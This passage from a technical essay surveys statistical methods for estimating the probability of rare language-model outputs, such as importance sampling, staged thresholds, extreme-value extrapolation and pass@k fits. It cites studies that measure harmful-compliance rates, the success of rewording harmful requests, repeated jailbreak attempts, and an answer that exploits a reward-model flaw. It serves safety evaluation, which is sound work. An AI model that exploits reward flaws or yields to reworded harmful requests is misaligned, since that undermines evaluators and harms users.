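The comparison sample has to be independent of the selection, but it doesn't have to be new. The evaluator can use candidates from other runs with the same prompt and settings, as long as the sample includes all the candidates from those runs, even the rejected ones. The evaluator can also use one pool of 10,000 answers to score any number of answers from outside the pool, but if that pool happens to be unrepresentative, it will distort all their scores.

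### Making rare outputs common

For rarer outcomes, researchers often use *importance sampling*. They draw from a different distribution, called the proposal, which produces the outcome more often, and then correct for the difference. If P is the base model and Q the proposal, each hit y counts as P(y)/Q(y) instead of one:

estimated share = (1/N) × (sum of P(y)/Q(y) over the hits).

Suppose 500 of 1,000 draws from the proposal are hits, and each hit is 5,000 times as probable under the proposal as under the base model. Each hit then counts as 1/5,000, so the total is 0.1. Dividing by the 1,000 draws gives an estimated share of 0.0001, or 13.3 bits, with a standard error under 0.05 bits. Sampling from the base model would take about a million draws to get 100 hits.

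Real proposals raise the probability of some hits far more than that of others. Suppose an outcome can arise in two ways, and the proposal almost never produces the one that accounts for 99% of the outcome's probability under the base model. Most runs will then estimate the share at a hundredth of its true value and overstate the score by 6.6 bits. The estimated share is still correct on average, but only because an occasional run contains a hit with a very large weight.

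Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested such methods on cases where they could check the answers. They estimated the probability that a random input makes a small model choose a particular next token. The model always picked its most probable token, so the randomness came from the inputs, not from sampling several answers to one prompt. They used three models with one to four layers and eight kinds of random input, and found the true probabilities by brute force, with 4.3 billion samples for each combination of model and input type. They then chose 256 tokens for each combination, with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, or 17 to 30 bits.

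Each method could run the model 65,536 times, few enough that plain sampling would produce the chosen token less than once on average. Two importance sampling methods, which search for inputs that favor the chosen token, did best. The third-best method splits the model's internal activations into two parts and combines parts from different samples as if they were independent, which turns n samples into n² artificial ones. A method that fitted a bell curve was barely better than guessing the same constant every time.

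Many of the estimates were zero, so Wu and Hilton adjusted them with a formula fitted to the known probabilities. Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that nobody would have those probabilities in practice. When they repeated the test without the adjustment, importance sampling often returned zero for the rarest tokens, which would mean infinite bits. The recombining method avoided zeros but overestimated the probabilities, especially the smallest ones. Parulekar and Liu's own method was less biased, but its estimates varied more. It did best or tied when overestimates and underestimates were penalized about equally, while the recombining method did better when underestimates were penalized much more. Underestimating the share exaggerates the optimization, so an evaluator who wants a cautious score may prefer the recombining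 method, which tends to overestimate.

Later work estimates the chance of rare answers to a single prompt, which is closer to what outcome bits require. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) estimates how often a model complies with harmful requests by sampling from an altered version that complies more often. If harmful answers were ranked first, this chance would be a better-or-equal share. Estimates from 1,000 of the altered model's answers mostly agreed with those from 10,000 ordinary samples, and 500 were enough for probabilities of around one in 10,000. The comparison left out requests for which none of the ordinary samples was harmful, so it didn't test the rarest cases. The method also needs access to the model's weights.

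*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) goes further by training a copy of the model to serve as the proposal. The training needs no examples of the rare event, only a signal that tends to rise as the event becomes more likely. A penalty keeps the copy from concentrating on a few easy ways of producing the event. The method was tested on more than 300 events, using GPT-2 Small and a 2.6-billion-parameter Gemma model. For one group of events with probabilities between one in ten million and one in a billion, it was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, with training included in the comparison.

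The estimates were still rough. On GPT-2, with 128 samples per estimate, 95% of estimates for events rarer than one in ten million fell within about 1.2 orders of magnitude of the truth, on average across events. This is an error of up to about four bits either way on a score of at least 23 bits. Yang and colleagues warn that the sample weights can't rule out that the proposal missed another way for the event to happen.

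### Working up the ranking in stages

Dorman and colleagues estimated a quantity very close to the better-or-equal share. They had a small model trained on children's stories continue one opening about a rhinoceros for 100 tokens, and ranked the continuations by how hard they were to read. They first drew 4.2 million continuations directly, then used about as many tokens on a method that repeatedly cuts a continuation at a random point, regenerates the rest, and accepts or rejects the new version. The acceptance rule tilts the distribution of samples toward extreme scores. By combining runs with different strengths of tilt, they reconstructed the base model's distribution of scores. Adding up the probability at and above a given score gives the better-or-equal share.

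The method measured probabilities orders of magnitude smaller than direct sampling can measure. However, doubling the length of the runs changed some estimates for extreme scores by nearly 100%. Dorman and colleagues think these estimates are likely of the right order of magnitude, which leaves an uncertainty of about three bits. When Yang and colleagues tried the method on their own events, it found no examples of any with a probability below about one in 100,000.

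Another approach raises the threshold in steps. Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) use it in *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* to estimate how often random prompts cause a model to write extremely long responses. They start with 1,000 prompts and keep the 100 with the longest responses. From these they generate 900 variants, rejecting any whose response falls below the current threshold, and again keep the top tenth. They repeat this until enough responses reach the target length. Each completed stage multiplies the estimated probability by 1/10, which adds 3.3 bits.

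The method requires only the model's responses, so it works on commercial systems. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, set to high reasoning effort, the estimated probability of producing at least 20,000 tokens was 0.00034, or 11.5 bits. The estimate took 3,700 responses. Plain sampling with the same number would have produced about one response that long. But Eshra and colleagues checked their method against direct sampling only for more common events, and changing the source of the random prompts changed some estimates by up to a factor of 100.

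They also note that ties can bias the result. If many responses tie at a threshold, more than a tenth may reach it, but the formula still multiplies by 1/10. A verifier's ranking is the extreme case because all failing programs tie, leaving no intermediate thresholds.

### Extrapolating beyond the sample

When drawing enough samples is infeasible, the remaining option is to extrapolate from those available. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) did this across prompts in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. They estimated the probability that the model gives a particular harmful output for each prompt, and aimed to predict the highest probability among tens of thousands of prompts from at most 1,000.

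Jones and colleagues use extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums. Under fairly general conditions, the upper tail of a distribution approaches one of three standard forms. They assume the Gumbel form for −ln(−ln p). The logarithm of the share of prompts above a given level is then a straight line, which they fit to the ten highest values.

This means that the bits needed on the easiest of n prompts fall as a power of n. Suppose the output has 20 bits on the easiest of 100 prompts and 15 on the easiest of 1,000. Each tenfold increase in n multiplies the bits by 3/4, so the forecast is 11.3 bits for 10,000 prompts and 8.4 for 100,000.

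In tests on up to 90,000 prompts, 72% of these forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true maximum. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or 5.6 bits, so some of the remaining 28% must have missed by far more. A simpler method, which fitted a curve to all the prompts instead of the top ten, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues caution that a fit to ten points can vary a lot by chance, and that a small set of prompts may not reach the part of the tail where the straight line holds. They also note that they did not test changes in the kind of prompt.

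An evaluator could fit a curve to the highest reward scores for a single prompt in the same way, but this would fail if the best-scoring answers were produced differently from the rest. In the earlier example, one answer in 1,000 exploits a flaw in the reward model. A sample of 100 has a 90% chance of containing no exploits, and a curve fitted to the ordinary answers could put the chance of scoring as high as an exploit at one in a billion. Dorman and colleagues found a real case of this. Many of the least readable continuations repeated a syllable such as "ru" dozens of times, and the model gave them surprisingly high probabilities for text so unlike its training data.

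If the scorer is a verifier and every sample fails, there is even less information to extrapolate from. We can't tell from the failures whether a success would take 12 bits of optimization or 100.

### What repeated-sampling curves reveal

Researchers have repeatedly sampled many models on sets of problems, usually to measure how much extra attempts help. The resulting pass@k curves are indirect evidence about the better-or-equal share. A correct answer has more bits of optimization when the model solves the problem less often, so a curve averaged over many problems reflects how the bits are distributed across them.

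Brown and colleagues collected a well-known set of such data in *Large Language Monkeys* (2024). *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) fits power laws to part of it. For Pythia 70M, a very small model, on 128 math problems, the fit is

−ln(pass@k) = 8.026 × k^(−0.194).

This gives a success rate of 0.03% with one sample, 3.7% with 100 and 26% with 10,000. A correct answer therefore has roughly 13 bits of optimization or fewer on about a quarter of the problems.

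No single problem follows this power law, because its chance of remaining unsolved shrinks exponentially with k, but a mixture of problems can produce it. Suppose the fraction of problems with success rates below p is p^b, for some constant b. After k attempts, the unsolved problems are mainly those with success rates below about 1/k, which make up about k^(−b) of the set. When most problems have been solved, −ln(pass@k) is close to the unsolved fraction, so it follows the same power law. Each further bit of difficulty, which corresponds to doubling k, multiplies the unsolved fraction by about 2^(−b).

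The pattern depends on having enough very hard problems. If every success rate were above 1%, almost nothing would remain unsolved after 1,000 attempts. If some problems were impossible, the curve would level off. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* also reports an exception, a version of Llama 3 8B whose failures under repeated attempts to bypass its safety training don't follow a power law. It is therefore risky to use a fitted curve to predict success far beyond the largest k tested.

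Angell and colleagues show that a single answer can be a poor guide to a model's other possible answers. They gave five models 313 harmful requests and compared the answer built by choosing the most probable token at each step with 10,000 random samples per request.

| Model | Harmful answer from the most probable tokens | At least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% of requests | 99.5% |
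| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B look equally safe after one answer but differ by ten percentage points after 10,000 answers. For Olmo-3-7B, 82% of the requests produced no harmful answers, so a harmful answer to any of these requests probably has at least 11.7 bits of optimization.

### Averaging over prompts

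An evaluator can average across prompts in several ways, with very different results. Suppose the base model succeeds half the time on one prompt and once in 1,000 tries on another. A success counts as 1 bit of optimization on the first prompt and about 10 bits on the second.

| Quantity averaged | Average | In bits | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bits | 5.5 | 5.5 | How rare is a success on each prompt, on average? |
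| Success rate | 0.25 | 2.0 | How often does one answer to a randomly chosen prompt succeed? |
| Draws until success | 501 | 9.0 | How much sampling does it take to solve every prompt? |

Averaging the bits suits a claim about optimization, because bits from independent prompts add. Suppose a draw succeeds once in 2 tries on an easy prompt and once in 1,000 on a hard one. One draw on each would succeed on both once in 2,000 tries, which is 11 bits in total, or 5.5 per prompt. The average success rate depends mostly on the easy prompt. It converts to 2.0 bits, and would still do so if success on the hard prompt became impossible. The average number of draws depends mostly on the hard prompt.

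Jones and colleagues used several of these summaries to measure how often a model chose misaligned actions across sets of ten questions, including the ordinary mean of the probabilities and the exponential of their mean logarithm, which is equivalent to averaging bits.

The choice matters even for a single request, because users word it differently. Angell and colleagues had another model reword each of 309 harmful requests in 25 ways, without changing the meaning or trying to trick the target model into complying. For one request to Llama-3.1-8B, the estimated chance of a harmful answer was 1.4 in 10 million with the original wording and 1.4 in 1,000 with the most effective rewording. A harmful answer therefore has 22.8 bits under the original wording and 9.5 under the rewording. An evaluator measuring a particular answer should use the wording that produced it. To estimate how often users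 will see such answers, the evaluator should average the probabilities over the wordings users choose.

An evaluator can't average the estimated bits directly when some prompts have no hits. Leaving those prompts out makes the average too low, because it then covers only the easier prompts. The median still works if fewer than half the prompts have no hits. The evaluator can also use the 11.7-bit limit for the missing scores if they report the result as a lower bound.

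Averaging also exposes a small bias. Because of the logarithm, the estimate log₂(N/k) is too high by about 0.72/k bits on average. With around ten hits per prompt, the bias is only 0.07 bits, well below the random error on one prompt. But averaging over 1,000 prompts reduces the random error to about 0.015 bits and leaves the bias unchanged. Evaluators can avoid the bias by drawing outputs for each prompt until the first hit and using the sum 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(M − 1) from Beirami and colleagues, where M is the number of draws. This estimate is unbiased, so although its random error on a single prompt can be up to about 1.9 bits, the average over 1,000 prompts is accurate to about 0.06 bits.
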